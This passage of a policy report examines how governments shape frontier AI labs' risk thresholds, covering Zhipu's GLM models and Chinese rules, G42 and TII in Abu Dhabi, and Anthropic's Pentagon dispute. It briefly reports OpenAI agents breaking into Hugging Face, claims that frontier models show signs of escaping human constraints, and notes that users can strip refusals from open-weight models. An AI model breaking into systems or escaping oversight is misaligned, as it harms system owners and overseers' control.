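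The Institute gave Zhipu a D-minus, ranking it fifth of nine companies, and found it more open than its Chinese peers. But the Institute's reviewers wrote that deferring entirely to government guidance amounts to "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI. They found nothing in Zhipu's early 2026 technical report on GLM-5 about whether the model could automate AI research, scheme against its developers or manipulate people.

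Zhipu published no results on GLM-5.2's hacking ability or safeguards, so outsiders had to test them. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it did not refuse any of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on known software flaws. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often than the American ones. The biology test did not check whether the answers were right, so it does not show that GLM-5.2 could help somebody make a weapon.

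CAISI is part of a government that wants American labs to stay ahead, but it described its methods and reported results that favoured Zhipu, including a finding that GLM-5.2 was probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models. The more serious limitation is that a user who runs a private copy of any open-weight model can remove its refusals altogether.

### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

Zhipu came closest to acting on a threshold in August 2026. It had trained GLM-5.3 in controlled environments to find security flaws. According to Zhipu's model card, *GLM-5.3*, hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of how far a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, up from 24.4 per cent for GLM-5.2. The best American models in Zhipu's comparison scored between 76 and 78 per cent.

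Zhipu gave the model to selected security partners and held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company presented this as its own decision. So Zhipu will delay a release, at least briefly, because of a dangerous ability. But it had published no threshold that explained the delay, and it announced the length in advance, even though the tests might have shown that the model should never be released. The weights are now public, and the model card includes benchmark scores but no results from the safety tests.

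Zhipu justifies open release by arguing that defenders need these tools too. It says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. It also acknowledged that it would have no control over how people modified or used GLM-5.3 once the weights were out. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register before using their models with the strongest hacking abilities, and that this requirement has no end date.

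Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned after the launch that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells closed models that compete with Zhipu's, and its own agents had broken into the Hugging Face platform weeks earlier. The same DeepLearning.AI article cites some evidence that the alarm was excessive. American and British government testers found that Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, never achieved the most severe type of attack in 41 ExploitBench tasks. That result is only weakly reassuring about GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4 per cent on the benchmark in Zhipu's tests, compared with 32.2 per cent for Kimi K3.

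### How the Chinese industry commitments differ from Seoul

In December 2024, Zhipu and sixteen other Chinese companies signed a domestic agreement, the AI Safety Commitments of China's AI Industry Alliance. The signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent, MiniMax and 01.AI. The table compares these commitments with the Seoul text, using the English version in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024).

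| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | I: throughout the model's life; companies consider outside evaluations | I and II: specialist teams assess risks and test models before release or update; no outside evaluators |
| Thresholds | II: levels of severe risk that would be intolerable without adequate mitigation | I: "realistic safety risk baselines", with no definition |
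| Safeguards | III: explain how measures will keep risk below the thresholds | I: set out how to identify and reduce risks; take suitable measures for open-source releases |
| Stopping | IV: in the extreme, do not develop or deploy | Nothing |
| Continued work on safety | V: keep investing in the ability to do all this | VI: research risks from agents and robots, including "uncontrollable elements" |
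| Responsibility within the company | VI: assign roles and resources | I: name a leader and set up a safety team |
| Publication | VII: report on implementation; share sensitive details with trusted actors | V: disclose safety measures and the model's abilities and limits |
| Role of government | II, VII and VIII: possible adviser, recipient of information and outside participant | Nothing specific; "oversight of all stakeholders" |
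| Data and computer security | A list of good practices covers cybersecurity and insider threats | III and IV: protect training data, user data and infrastructure |

The Chinese commitments are more detailed on data security and cover open-source releases directly, which matters for a company like Zhipu. They are much weaker on thresholds. A "baseline" could mean a level of bioweapon ability or an acceptable rate of wrong answers, and companies have not promised any particular response if they cross it. The testing clause prioritizes a model's understanding, reasoning and performance in fields such as education, healthcare and finance, and does not mention weapons or hacking. A July 2025 update added a seventh commitment, on international dialogue and public education, according to the Future of Life Institute.

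Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when the government wanted to show that it welcomed AI after an earlier crackdown on technology companies. He also explains that the government is involved even though the Chinese text leaves it out. The industry ministry guides the alliance, and a think tank under the ministry announced the commitments. The alliance's earlier pledges and recommendations shaped later Chinese regulation of recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A vague promise in this form may therefore become a legal duty, which can't be expected of the Seoul text in most countries. However, the baselines are still undefined two years later.

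Zhipu signed both documents, and signing the Chinese one does not release it from the other. It still has to publish a framework with thresholds and conditions for stopping.

### What Chinese law requires

China's main rules for chatbots, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, came into force in August 2023. A company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The company is responsible for what the model produces. It must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content inciting the overthrow of the socialist system. The rules also ban the promotion of terrorism, ethnic hatred and obscenity.

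A technical document from 2024 set numerical thresholds for these rules. A developer needs a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of those it is tested on. The questions mostly cover political content, discrimination and other unlawful speech. The Future of Life Institute found that the national standard that followed does not mention frontier AI risks. The standard is formally voluntary, but regulators use its requirements when they review chatbots.

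Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, covers much more serious dangers, including the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It calls on developers to prevent "loss of control risks that could threaten the survival and development of humanity". It also suggests grading risks by how capable a system is, where people use it and how widely. But the framework is guidance, and it sets no capability level at which a developer must stop.

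The table separates what these rules do for the public from what they do for the regime.

| Rule | Force | Protects the public from severe harm | Protects the regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Binding | Slightly: ban on promoting terrorism, but no test of weapons or hacking ability | Strongly: political censorship and registration |
| Basic security standard for generative AI | Voluntary, but used in reviews | Slightly: security of data and models | Strongly: tests of political content |
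| Labels on AI-generated content, 2025 | Binding | Slightly: helps people spot fraud and fakes | Partly: hidden labels help officials trace content |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Guidance | Potentially strongly: weapons and loss of control | Partly: also covers threats to ideology and social order |

China's binding AI rules are strongest where the regime is at risk, but its rules about severe harm to the public are not binding. The Future of Life Institute's summary of Chinese regulation lists only speeches and non-binding guidance under existential safety.

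Suppose Zhipu built a model that would both discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings and coach a novice through making a pathogen. The first ability could keep a public chatbot off the Chinese market, but Zhipu would have no published score to check the second against. The 2023 measures also exempt research and development that is not offered to the public in mainland China, so they probably would not stop Zhipu from posting the weights on a foreign website. Officials could still intervene under biosecurity or criminal law, or by phoning the company, but neither Zhipu nor the public could predict when.

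This may change, because China's economic planning agency announced on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (November 2026). Standards that apply from development onward could close the gap for models that a company never offers to the Chinese public. The drafts should show whether the standards include thresholds for severe risks.

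### Can an authoritarian state be trusted with any threshold?

China's content rules fit the view that its government will bend every rule to stay in power and so cannot be trusted to set a threshold for anything. That view fits less well with what Chinese institutions have published about loss of control.

In November 2026, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026). Essays in Qiushi signal to officials which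 ideas are safe to act on. This one doesn't bind any company, and it also serves China's diplomacy, since Beijing wants a larger role in global AI governance.

Chinese leaders use "control" in different senses when they talk about technology. Premier Li Qiang said in 2025 that AI "must remain a tool to be harnessed and controlled by humans". That is a statement about safety, but a system that obeyed its human operators perfectly would satisfy it even if the operators were secret police. The Future of Life Institute lists Li's statement beside a call from President Xi Jinping for "independent, controllable" hardware and software. Xi was talking about chips and self-reliance, so his call is poor evidence that he worries about runaway AI.

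The best evidence against blanket distrust is a more technical document, the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published it in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. The framework sets yellow and red lines. A yellow line is an early warning, and a developer whose model crosses it should strengthen safeguards and restrict access to the model. A red line marks an intolerable risk, at which the developer should suspend development or deployment. The developer judges how close a model is to a line by looking at the setting in which the model will run, the source of the threat and the abilities that would make the harm possible.

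The two organisations' framework covers misuse for cyberattacks and biological weapons as well as loss of control. Shanghai AI Laboratory tested existing models against such red lines in a companion report the same month, and no model crossed one. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and the researchers could not rule out that most had also reached it for biological and chemical risks.

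This is close to what Zhipu promised in Seoul, including the condition for stopping. A state-backed Chinese institute published it without apparent difficulty, so China's political system alone does not explain why Zhipu has published nothing. Democracies can also lack a binding threshold. The US executive order of June 2026 ruled out compulsory licensing, and the framework that followed is secret.

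Even good thresholds only work if somebody reports that a model has crossed one. China has a bad record on such reporting even for epidemics, where the regime's interests match the public's. In January 2020, police in Wuhan, where local officials feared blame more than the virus, reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new disease. The police revoked the reprimand that March after central government investigators recommended it, but by then the virus had spread and Li had died of it. An engineer who finds that a national champion's model has crossed a red line could face the same pressure, and the Future of Life Institute found no clear whistleblowing channel at Zhipu.

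China's government, though authoritarian, could plausibly set a sound threshold for bioweapons or loss of control. There is much less reason to trust it to learn promptly, and admit publicly, that a Chinese model had crossed that threshold. It should not be trusted to set the thresholds for surveillance or censorship.

### Who inside China could object?

If the new legislation strictly limited hacking ability but exempted the security services, Zhipu could object in private. Companies have changed Chinese AI rules before. The April 2023 draft of the generative AI measures would have made developers guarantee that training data was accurate, and would have covered research as well as public services. After companies and scholars criticized it, the final version required only effective steps to improve the data and exempted research that developers did not offer to the public. There was room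 to argue in that case, but the objectors wanted looser rules and the government wanted growth. An objection to the security services' exemption would not have a similar government interest behind it.

Chinese courts offer a lab little help. Under China's Administrative Litigation Law, a company can sue over an official decision that affects it, such as a penalty. But it cannot directly challenge a regulation or acts of state in defence and foreign affairs, and the courts work under the Party's leadership. Journalists could not easily take up the case either. Reuters reported in 2025 that Beijing had told DeepSeek not to talk to the media without approval.

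Scientists and executives have more freedom to talk about dangers that the state also fears. In October 2025, Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, signed an international statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Zeng Yi, who heads a Beijing institute for AI safety, sat on the panel that graded Zhipu for the Future of Life Institute. Neither act challenged a limit the Chinese government had set for its own benefit.

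Effective opposition is most likely to come from another part of the state. The internet regulator, the industry ministry and the planning agency have different missions, and one could resist a rule that gave another more power. But they would argue in private over their own interests, and none of them represents the people the police watch.

Because Zhipu releases its weights, CAISI could examine GLM-5.2 without asking Zhipu or the Chinese government for permission, an advantage that foreign testers have over domestic critics. Releasing the weights makes Zhipu's models easier to check but also harder to control. Testers can measure what a model can do, but they can't learn from these tests how Chinese agencies use it, and they can start only once anyone else can download the model.

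## What happens when the state owns or controls the lab, as with G42 and TII in Abu Dhabi?

When a state runs an AI lab, the home government's "input" on a red line comes from people who already run the lab. Two of the original Seoul signatories are in this position, both in Abu Dhabi, the largest and richest emirate in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). G42 is a technology group with American shareholders, but its chairman is the UAE's national security adviser. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) is a research institute of the Abu Dhabi government. TII had not published capability thresholds by METR's last count, but G42 has, so state control does not prevent a lab from setting a red line, though it is harder to find anyone in Abu Dhabi who could hold the lab to it.

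### Who owns and runs G42

G42 builds data centres, sells cloud services and develops AI models, including Jais, a family of Arabic language models. It is a private company and does not publish the size of each shareholder's stake. Its known investors include the state investment fund Mubadala, the American private equity firm Silver Lake, and Microsoft. In July 2026 G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal.

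The chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is a younger brother of the UAE's president. A federal decree made him national security adviser in 2016, according to Outlook India's *Who Is Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed?* He still held that post in October 2026 and was also deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi, as The National's *Sheikh Tahnoon holds talks with US venture capitalist David Fialkow* (2026) shows.

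The table lists the seven directors named in Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting*, an account of the board's last meeting of 2025. The state offices shown for Al Mubarak and Al Zaabi are the ones Silver Lake listed when it invested in 2021. The last column shows which directors also sit on Abu Dhabi's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, the emirate's main body for AI policy.

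| G42 director | Main position elsewhere or in G42 | Seat on the AI council |
|---|---|---|
| Sheikh Tahnoon (chairman) | National security adviser; deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi | Chairman |
| Khaldoon Al Mubarak | Chief executive of Mubadala | Secretary general |
| Jassem Al Zaabi | Chairman of Abu Dhabi's Department of Finance | Member |
| Peng Xiao | Chief executive of G42 | Member |
| Martin Edelman | General counsel of G42 | None |
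| Brad Smith | President of Microsoft | None |
| Egon Durban | Co-chief executive of Silver Lake | None |

The ruler of Abu Dhabi, who is also the UAE's president, created the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council in January 2024. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *UAE President issues law establishing Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council* describes its original task as developing and carrying out policy on AI research, infrastructure and investment, and does not mention regulation. When the ruler changed the council's membership on 12 February 2025 (Akin, *UAE President Issues Resolution Reconstituting AIATC*, 2025), the government wrote that the council had been "regulating" AI policy since it began. A later announcement, Abu Dhabi Media Office's *UAE President issues resolution reconstituting Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council*, credits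 the council with driving both regulation and investment.

Four of G42's seven named directors therefore sit on the eleven-member council that regulates and funds AI in Abu Dhabi. In March 2024 the council also created MGX, a technology investment firm, with Mubadala and G42 as founding partners, according to the UAE Embassy's *Abu Dhabi Launches Comprehensive Global Investment Strategy on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

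The UAE also has a federal minister for AI, and G42 writes that oversight "lies with the UAE Ministry of AI". A minister could in principle be more independent than the council, but the president has the final say on who becomes one. A minister who wanted to stop a G42 model would also have to confront the president's brother.

### How G42's framework works

G42 published its Frontier AI Safety Framework on 6 February 2025, just before the Paris summit. METR and SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, helped write it. This gave G42 better expertise than it had in-house, but METR was therefore not a complete outsider when it later compared G42's framework with others.

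METR quotes the framework's two capability thresholds. A model crosses the biological threshold if it enables someone with "only introductory biology experience" to develop a biological weapon, or if it helps design new weapons that could do substantially more damage. A model crosses the cyber threshold if it automates powerful attacks that could cause critical damage, whether or not the targets are secured.

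The biological threshold covers a beginner making any biological weapon and anybody designing a much worse one, but it does not clearly cover a trained team that wants help with a known pathogen. A government weapons programme would usually employ trained people. They need far less help than a beginner, so a model could be useful to them before reaching the threshold.

G42 has also described its thresholds inconsistently. G42 (2025) said in its launch announcement that they covered "autonomous decision-making risks", which would bring the framework closer to addressing loss of control. But its online summary lists autonomous operation and advanced manipulation only as "potential future additions", and METR's comparison lists only biology and cyber as covered by the framework.

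G42 first uses public and in-house benchmarks to check whether a model has crossed a threshold. If the model scores below another developer's model that is definitely under the threshold, G42 presumes that its own is too. If the benchmarks cannot rule out a dangerous ability, G42 runs deeper tests, in which testers try to bring out the model's full ability with better prompts, further training and tools. They may test a model built for Arabic or Hindi in that language, which is sensible because safeguards that work in English can fail in other languages.

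The presumption saves a smaller lab from running expensive tests on models that are far behind the best ones. It is less reliable for a specialised model, which might do poorly on a general benchmark but still be good at one dangerous task. G42 acknowledges a related problem with biological design tools, such as models that propose new proteins, and says it needs new ways to evaluate them.

The test results determine which protections a model needs. Deployment levels address misuse of a product G42 has released, and security levels address attempts to steal the model weights or other sensitive data.

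| Level | Protection against misuse | Protection against theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No special measures for catastrophic abilities | No special measures; the model may be suitable for open release |
| 2 | A determined user cannot reliably get weapons advice or automate powerful cyberattacks | Theft is highly unlikely, even by a state-sponsored group |
| 3 | The model withstands sophisticated attempts at misuse | The weights withstand concerted, state-backed attempts at theft |
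| 4 | The model withstands concerted, state-backed attempts at misuse | The weights withstand concerted, state-backed attempts at theft |

Security levels 3 and 4 set almost the same standard, although G42 calls level 4 the maximum in its online summary. An auditor would have trouble telling which of the two a data centre had reached.

G42 must restrict a model's deployment if it cannot reach the necessary deployment level, and must pause further development of the model's abilities if it cannot reach the necessary security level. These are real conditions for stopping, which many better-known labs have avoided or weakened. The requirement to restrict deployment is the weaker one, because G42 could satisfy it by selling the model only to selected customers, including the government.

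G42 has not yet defined its higher thresholds. When a model reaches the current one, the company will "define a more advanced threshold" that requires stronger protections, such as level 3. By then G42 will already own a valuable model, and its shareholders will have a reason to want the next threshold set high.

### Who enforces the framework inside G42?

A Frontier AI Governance Board oversees the framework. At the launch, its four members were all G42 staff: the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. The chief responsible AI officer, Andrew Jackson, was also chief executive of Inception, the G42 company that built its suite of safety tests and develops models including Jais. The general counsel, Martin Edelman, also sits on G42's board of directors.

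The governance board investigates possible breaches and passes serious ones to G42's Executive Leadership Committee. The committee also approves changes to the framework, so executives can rewrite the rules that are supposed to restrain them. An outside reviewer is to check each year whether the framework is adequate, which is different from checking whether G42 has followed it. However, G42 said in its launch announcement that the yearly reviews would also "ensure compliance".

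Cabral reported in *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches AI safety framework* that G42 would set up basic security protocols within six months and put the framework into operation within a year, by about February 2026.

G42 published its first public report, the *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), on time that October. It describes a larger system of committees than the company had described in February. One committee evaluates frontier models and sensitive uses. Another reviews other AI products and can halt a project in extreme cases. Above both is an Executive Council, which the report describes as "ready to actively engage", suggesting that it had not yet done much. Staff can report concerns through an anonymous hotline run by an outside company, and 92 per cent of full-time employees had completed basic training.

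The report contains much less evidence about models. It gives no results of tests against the biological or cyber thresholds and describes no case in which G42 delayed or cancelled a model. External audits were only planned: "we will conduct annual external governance audits to ensure compliance". G42 did have some means of testing, since it had launched a public ranking of models' cyber, chemical and biological risks in February. The 2025 report mostly covers procedures, and a later edition would need to include test results and an auditor's findings for outsiders to judge whether those procedures work.

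The Executive Council gets its authority from G42's chief executive and reports to the board and, where required, to the shareholders. In a private company, this can be a useful check on managers, but at G42 it means reporting to Sheikh Tahnoon and a state fund.

### What if the Emirati government wants the dangerous model?

Suppose G42 trains a model that can break into well-defended networks without human help, and the UAE's security services want to use it against a foreign government. The model has crossed the cyber threshold, so G42 must protect it from misuse and theft. But the deployment levels are meant to deny "bad actors" access, and G42 would be unlikely to count its own government among them. It could hand over the model and say it had restricted deployment to a trusted customer.

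An engineer who objected could go to the governance board, which could pass the complaint to the executives and then to the board of directors. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs the board of directors, and as national security adviser he would have an interest in the operation. Smith and Durban could object, but they are only two of the seven named directors. The engineer could go to Abu Dhabi's AI council instead, but Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs it.

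The framework's security levels account for hostile states. Level 2 covers theft by state-sponsored groups, and level 3 is for models that could "uplift state programs", wording broad enough to include an Emirati programme. But level 3 guards only against theft, and a home state has no need to steal the model. G42 also says it will engage with government agencies to "help shape emerging standards", which makes the government a partner in writing rules but does not settle what happens when the government is the customer.

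When G42 passes a model to an outside partner, it can attach conditions, including limits on what the partner may use the model for. The example G42 gives is mild, a duty to tell people when they are talking to an AI. The company also says it follows strict requirements, modelled on the EU's AI Act, for high-risk systems in areas such as policing and migration. However, it keeps the records of its most sensitive uses in a separate repository, so outsiders cannot see whether it has ever refused a police or intelligence request. Managers can also apply for exceptions to the company's responsible AI policy.

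G42 has already been linked to alleged state surveillance. In 2019 the New York Times reported that US officials believed ToTok, a popular messaging app, was a spying tool for the Emirati government. The Associated Press found company records that linked the app to G42. ToTok's co-founder denied that it spied on users, but Apple and Google removed it from their app stores. A safety framework with thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks would not have applied to ToTok, because tracking people through a messaging app requires no advanced AI.

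The government is also becoming a larger customer. Abu Dhabi plans to become the world's first "fully AI-native government" by 2027, and G42's directors want to expand the use of AI agents in government services. Most of that work, such as processing permits, will be harmless, but it gives G42 a commercial reason, on top of the political one, not to refuse its most important client.

### What Microsoft's agreement with G42 covers

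In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42 in return for a minority stake and a board seat, which Brad Smith took. G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud. The two companies also signed a binding agreement, developed in close consultation with the American and Emirati governments, to reassure Washington that advanced chips and models would not leak to China or other unauthorised users.

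G42 had reduced its Chinese ties before the deal. In December 2023 Peng Xiao told the Financial Times that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because, he said, it could not work fully with both sides. In January 2024 the chairman of a US congressional committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider export restrictions on G42 over alleged links to Chinese military companies. G42 denied the links. By February G42 had sold its holdings in Chinese companies, including TikTok's owner. The separation was less complete than it looked, because G42's technology investment fund passed to Lunate, another firm in the business network that Sheikh Tahnoon oversees.

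*The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the UAE as having an interest in hedging between the United States and China. It therefore recommends that US officials ask what the Emirati government is doing about Chinese ties at technology companies other than G42, since a promise from G42 doesn't stop the government from using another company.

The companies have described the agreement but have not published the full text. Microsoft says it covers physical and computer security, export control compliance, checks on customers' identities, and responsible use of AI. Smith told Reuters in May 2024 that Microsoft could seek financial penalties from G42 through arbitration in London. This is an unusual advantage for a limit on a state-controlled lab, because neither an Emirati court nor the council would decide the dispute.

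The agreement's value as a red line depends on whose model G42 is using. If an Emirati ministry uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud, OpenAI's thresholds and Microsoft's conditions apply, and Microsoft can cut off the service. If the ministry uses a model G42 trained itself, Microsoft has less influence. Nothing the companies have disclosed gives Microsoft or the US government the right to set G42's capability thresholds, test its models against them or veto a release.

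Microsoft will sometimes enforce a use limit against a foreign government. In September 2025 it disabled certain services for an Israeli military unit after the Guardian reported that the unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. The case shows how much such limits depend on outside information. Journalists found the problem, and Emirati journalists would take a much greater risk in reporting on their own security services.

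Microsoft would also lose more by leaving the UAE now than it would have in 2024. The $15.2 billion investment described by the Abu Dhabi Media Office is Microsoft's total planned spending in the UAE from 2023 to 2029. Most of it is for data centres and operations, and it includes the $1.5 billion Microsoft paid for its stake in G42. Brad Smith's seat on G42's board could give Microsoft early warning of a dangerous decision, but Microsoft is also G42's supplier and business partner.

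*U.S. AI Statecraft*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, finds that Emirati and Saudi deals vary widely in how much operational control Americans keep and how clear the governance is, so other partnerships between American companies and Gulf states may offer more protection or less. An agreement about who runs a data centre can stop unauthorised access to its chips but still leave the owner free to train a dangerous model on them, unless the contract also covers training.

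### TII and the Falcon models

TII is hardly separate from the state. It opened in 2020 as the applied research arm of the Advanced Technology Research Council, an Abu Dhabi government body that sets research priorities and provides funding. TII has no outside shareholder like Microsoft. If it asked its home government for input on a threshold, it would be asking its parent organisation.

Faisal Al Bannai, the parent council's secretary general, also sits on Abu Dhabi's AI council with the G42 directors. He has chaired EDGE, the UAE's state-owned defence group, and he founded the cybersecurity company DarkMatter. In 2019 Reuters reported that former US intelligence staff at DarkMatter had helped the UAE hack activists, journalists and rival governments. A year earlier, Al Bannai had denied that the company did such hacking.

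TII's research includes cryptography, autonomous robots, secure communications and directed energy, which covers high-powered lasers and electromagnetic beams. Much of this work has civilian uses, but it also allows one government organisation to develop a language model, a drone that might use it and the secure link between them. If TII limited the use of its models in autonomous weapons, it would have to apply that limit to itself.

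The institute is best known for Falcon, a family of language models that anyone can download. Falcon 40B came out in May 2023 under a licence that required royalties from some commercial users, but TII soon switched to Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that sets no limits on how people use the model. Falcon 180B, released that September, was then one of the largest open models. Its licence included an acceptable use policy and required companies to get permission before offering the model as a hosted service. TII has released later generations, including Falcon 3 and Falcon-H1, under its own licence, which is based on Apache but adds an acceptable use policy.

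That policy bans unlawful use, harm to people, harmful disinformation and harassment, but TII has little chance of enforcing these use limits on private copies of the model.

TII can reasonably argue that its models are not yet dangerous. The Seoul text defines frontier AI as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and the largest Falcon-H1 model has only 34 billion parameters, far fewer than the best open models from China. But TII signed the text anyway, and being behind justifies a short framework rather than none. METR reports that Magic, an American company that makes coding models, dealt with the same problem by naming a benchmark score at which it would need to run full safety tests. TII could adopt a similar trigger with little effort. Outsiders would then know when to expect full safety tests and whether TII would stop releasing weights at that point.

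### What Emirati rules require

The UAE has many documents about AI ethics but no known law that sets a capability threshold for severe risks. The national sources listed in G42's 2025 report are a strategy for 2031, ethics principles, guidelines on AI and robotics, and a July 2024 charter. The charter's twelve principles include safety, privacy and human oversight. These documents set out general values but don't specify what level of a model's biological or hacking ability would require a company to stop.

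The UAE signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023. In May 2024 it signed the Seoul ministerial statement, which recognised the need to identify thresholds for severe risks, including help with biological and chemical weapons. Because the UAE is also a party to the Biological Weapons Convention, the Seoul commitments' clause on international agreements applies to G42's and TII's thresholds for bioweapons.

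Emirati law offers less protection when the risk comes from the state. The 2021 federal data protection law exempts government data, government bodies that process personal data, and personal data held by security and judicial authorities. A private clinic that feeds patient records into a model therefore has legal duties that the security services do not have. The 2021 cybercrime law punishes people who spread false information or damage the state's reputation online, which gives potential whistleblowers good reason to stay silent.

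The UAE relies less than China on detailed binding rules and more on officials running the main companies. Sheikh Tahnoon can make G42 act cautiously without a statute, but this leaves nobody else with a statute to invoke if he changes his mind.

### Does state ownership make AI development safer?

G42 presents state support as something that lets it plan for the long term. It describes a "sustained commitment to long-term investment" in responsible AI and says it wants to replace temporary fixes with lasting systems. The argument has some merit, because a wealthy state, unlike the private labs that weakened their pledges to pause, could afford to delay a model for a year and fund safety research that no customer would buy. G42, Microsoft and an Abu Dhabi university have founded the Responsible AI Future Foundation, which G42 says is independent of its founders and will be one of the largest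 institutes of its kind.

The UAE also has a strong interest in keeping the trust of the United States. It cannot make the most advanced AI chips, and one serious misuse of American technology could end its access. This dependence on foreign suppliers may make a small country like the UAE behave more carefully than a large country without it.

But a state owner can be as impatient as a private one. Abu Dhabi's leaders see AI as a replacement for oil income and have set a 2027 deadline for an AI-run bureaucracy. They are also competing with Saudi Arabia and others for chips and talent. In July 2026 G42 joined Nvidia's alliance for open and secure AI, and Peng Xiao said that "frontier open models are essential" (Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*). Open models could reduce dependence on a few American labs, but they also make a late decision to pause much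 less useful.

G42 published a framework before TII did, even though the state controls TII more completely. If state support itself produced caution, TII should have been at least as quick. G42 had American investors, American suppliers and a reputation to repair in Washington, so the order fits the view that it acted because outsiders had something it wanted. But two labs are too few to prove the cause, and TII may simply have thought its models too weak to need a framework.

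Besides a framework, Microsoft and any new American shareholders could insist that people from outside G42 sit on the governance board, with access to test results and the right to publish a disagreement. They could also require an audit of sensitive government uses by someone whom neither the company nor the AI council appoints. Sheikh Tahnoon could still overrule them, but people who do not work for him would know that he had.

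## What happens when the home government is the lab's military customer?

A US lab can refuse its government's military terms, but the government can penalize it for refusing. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on keeping two limits, and the Pentagon declared the company a risk to national security. One federal court struck down part of the government's response in August, and another upheld a separate part in September. US officials don't run Anthropic the way Abu Dhabi's leaders run G42, so they had to act against it from outside. The resulting lawsuits produced a public record, which a disagreement inside G42 probably would not.

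### How the contract broke down

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into its work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed and sets out the facts neither side disputed.

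Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for the public. They permitted offensive hacking, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence gathering. But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose and fire on a target without a person deciding. Anthropic could enforce these limits only through the contract. It could not see what the military typed into Claude, or alter or switch off a model once the military had installed it.

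In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put such a clause into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous warfare.

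Dario Amodei gave a different reason for each ban. He told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI made things possible that existing law "was not written to address". A developer usually knows more than its customer about how reliable a model is, so his argument about autonomous warfare deserves some deference. His argument about surveillance is an opinion about what the law should be, and a company has no special authority on that.

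Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier's products endanger national security systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because they imply that the company is both a danger to national security and essential to it.

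Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.

The formal designation followed on 3 March. It relied on a four-page risk assessment by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the letter, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

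### Why a fight over use limits matters for capability thresholds

The dispute was over use limits, which applied to any version of Claude, not over capability thresholds. But a government that can punish a lab for a use limit may also be able to punish it for a safeguard that a capability threshold requires.

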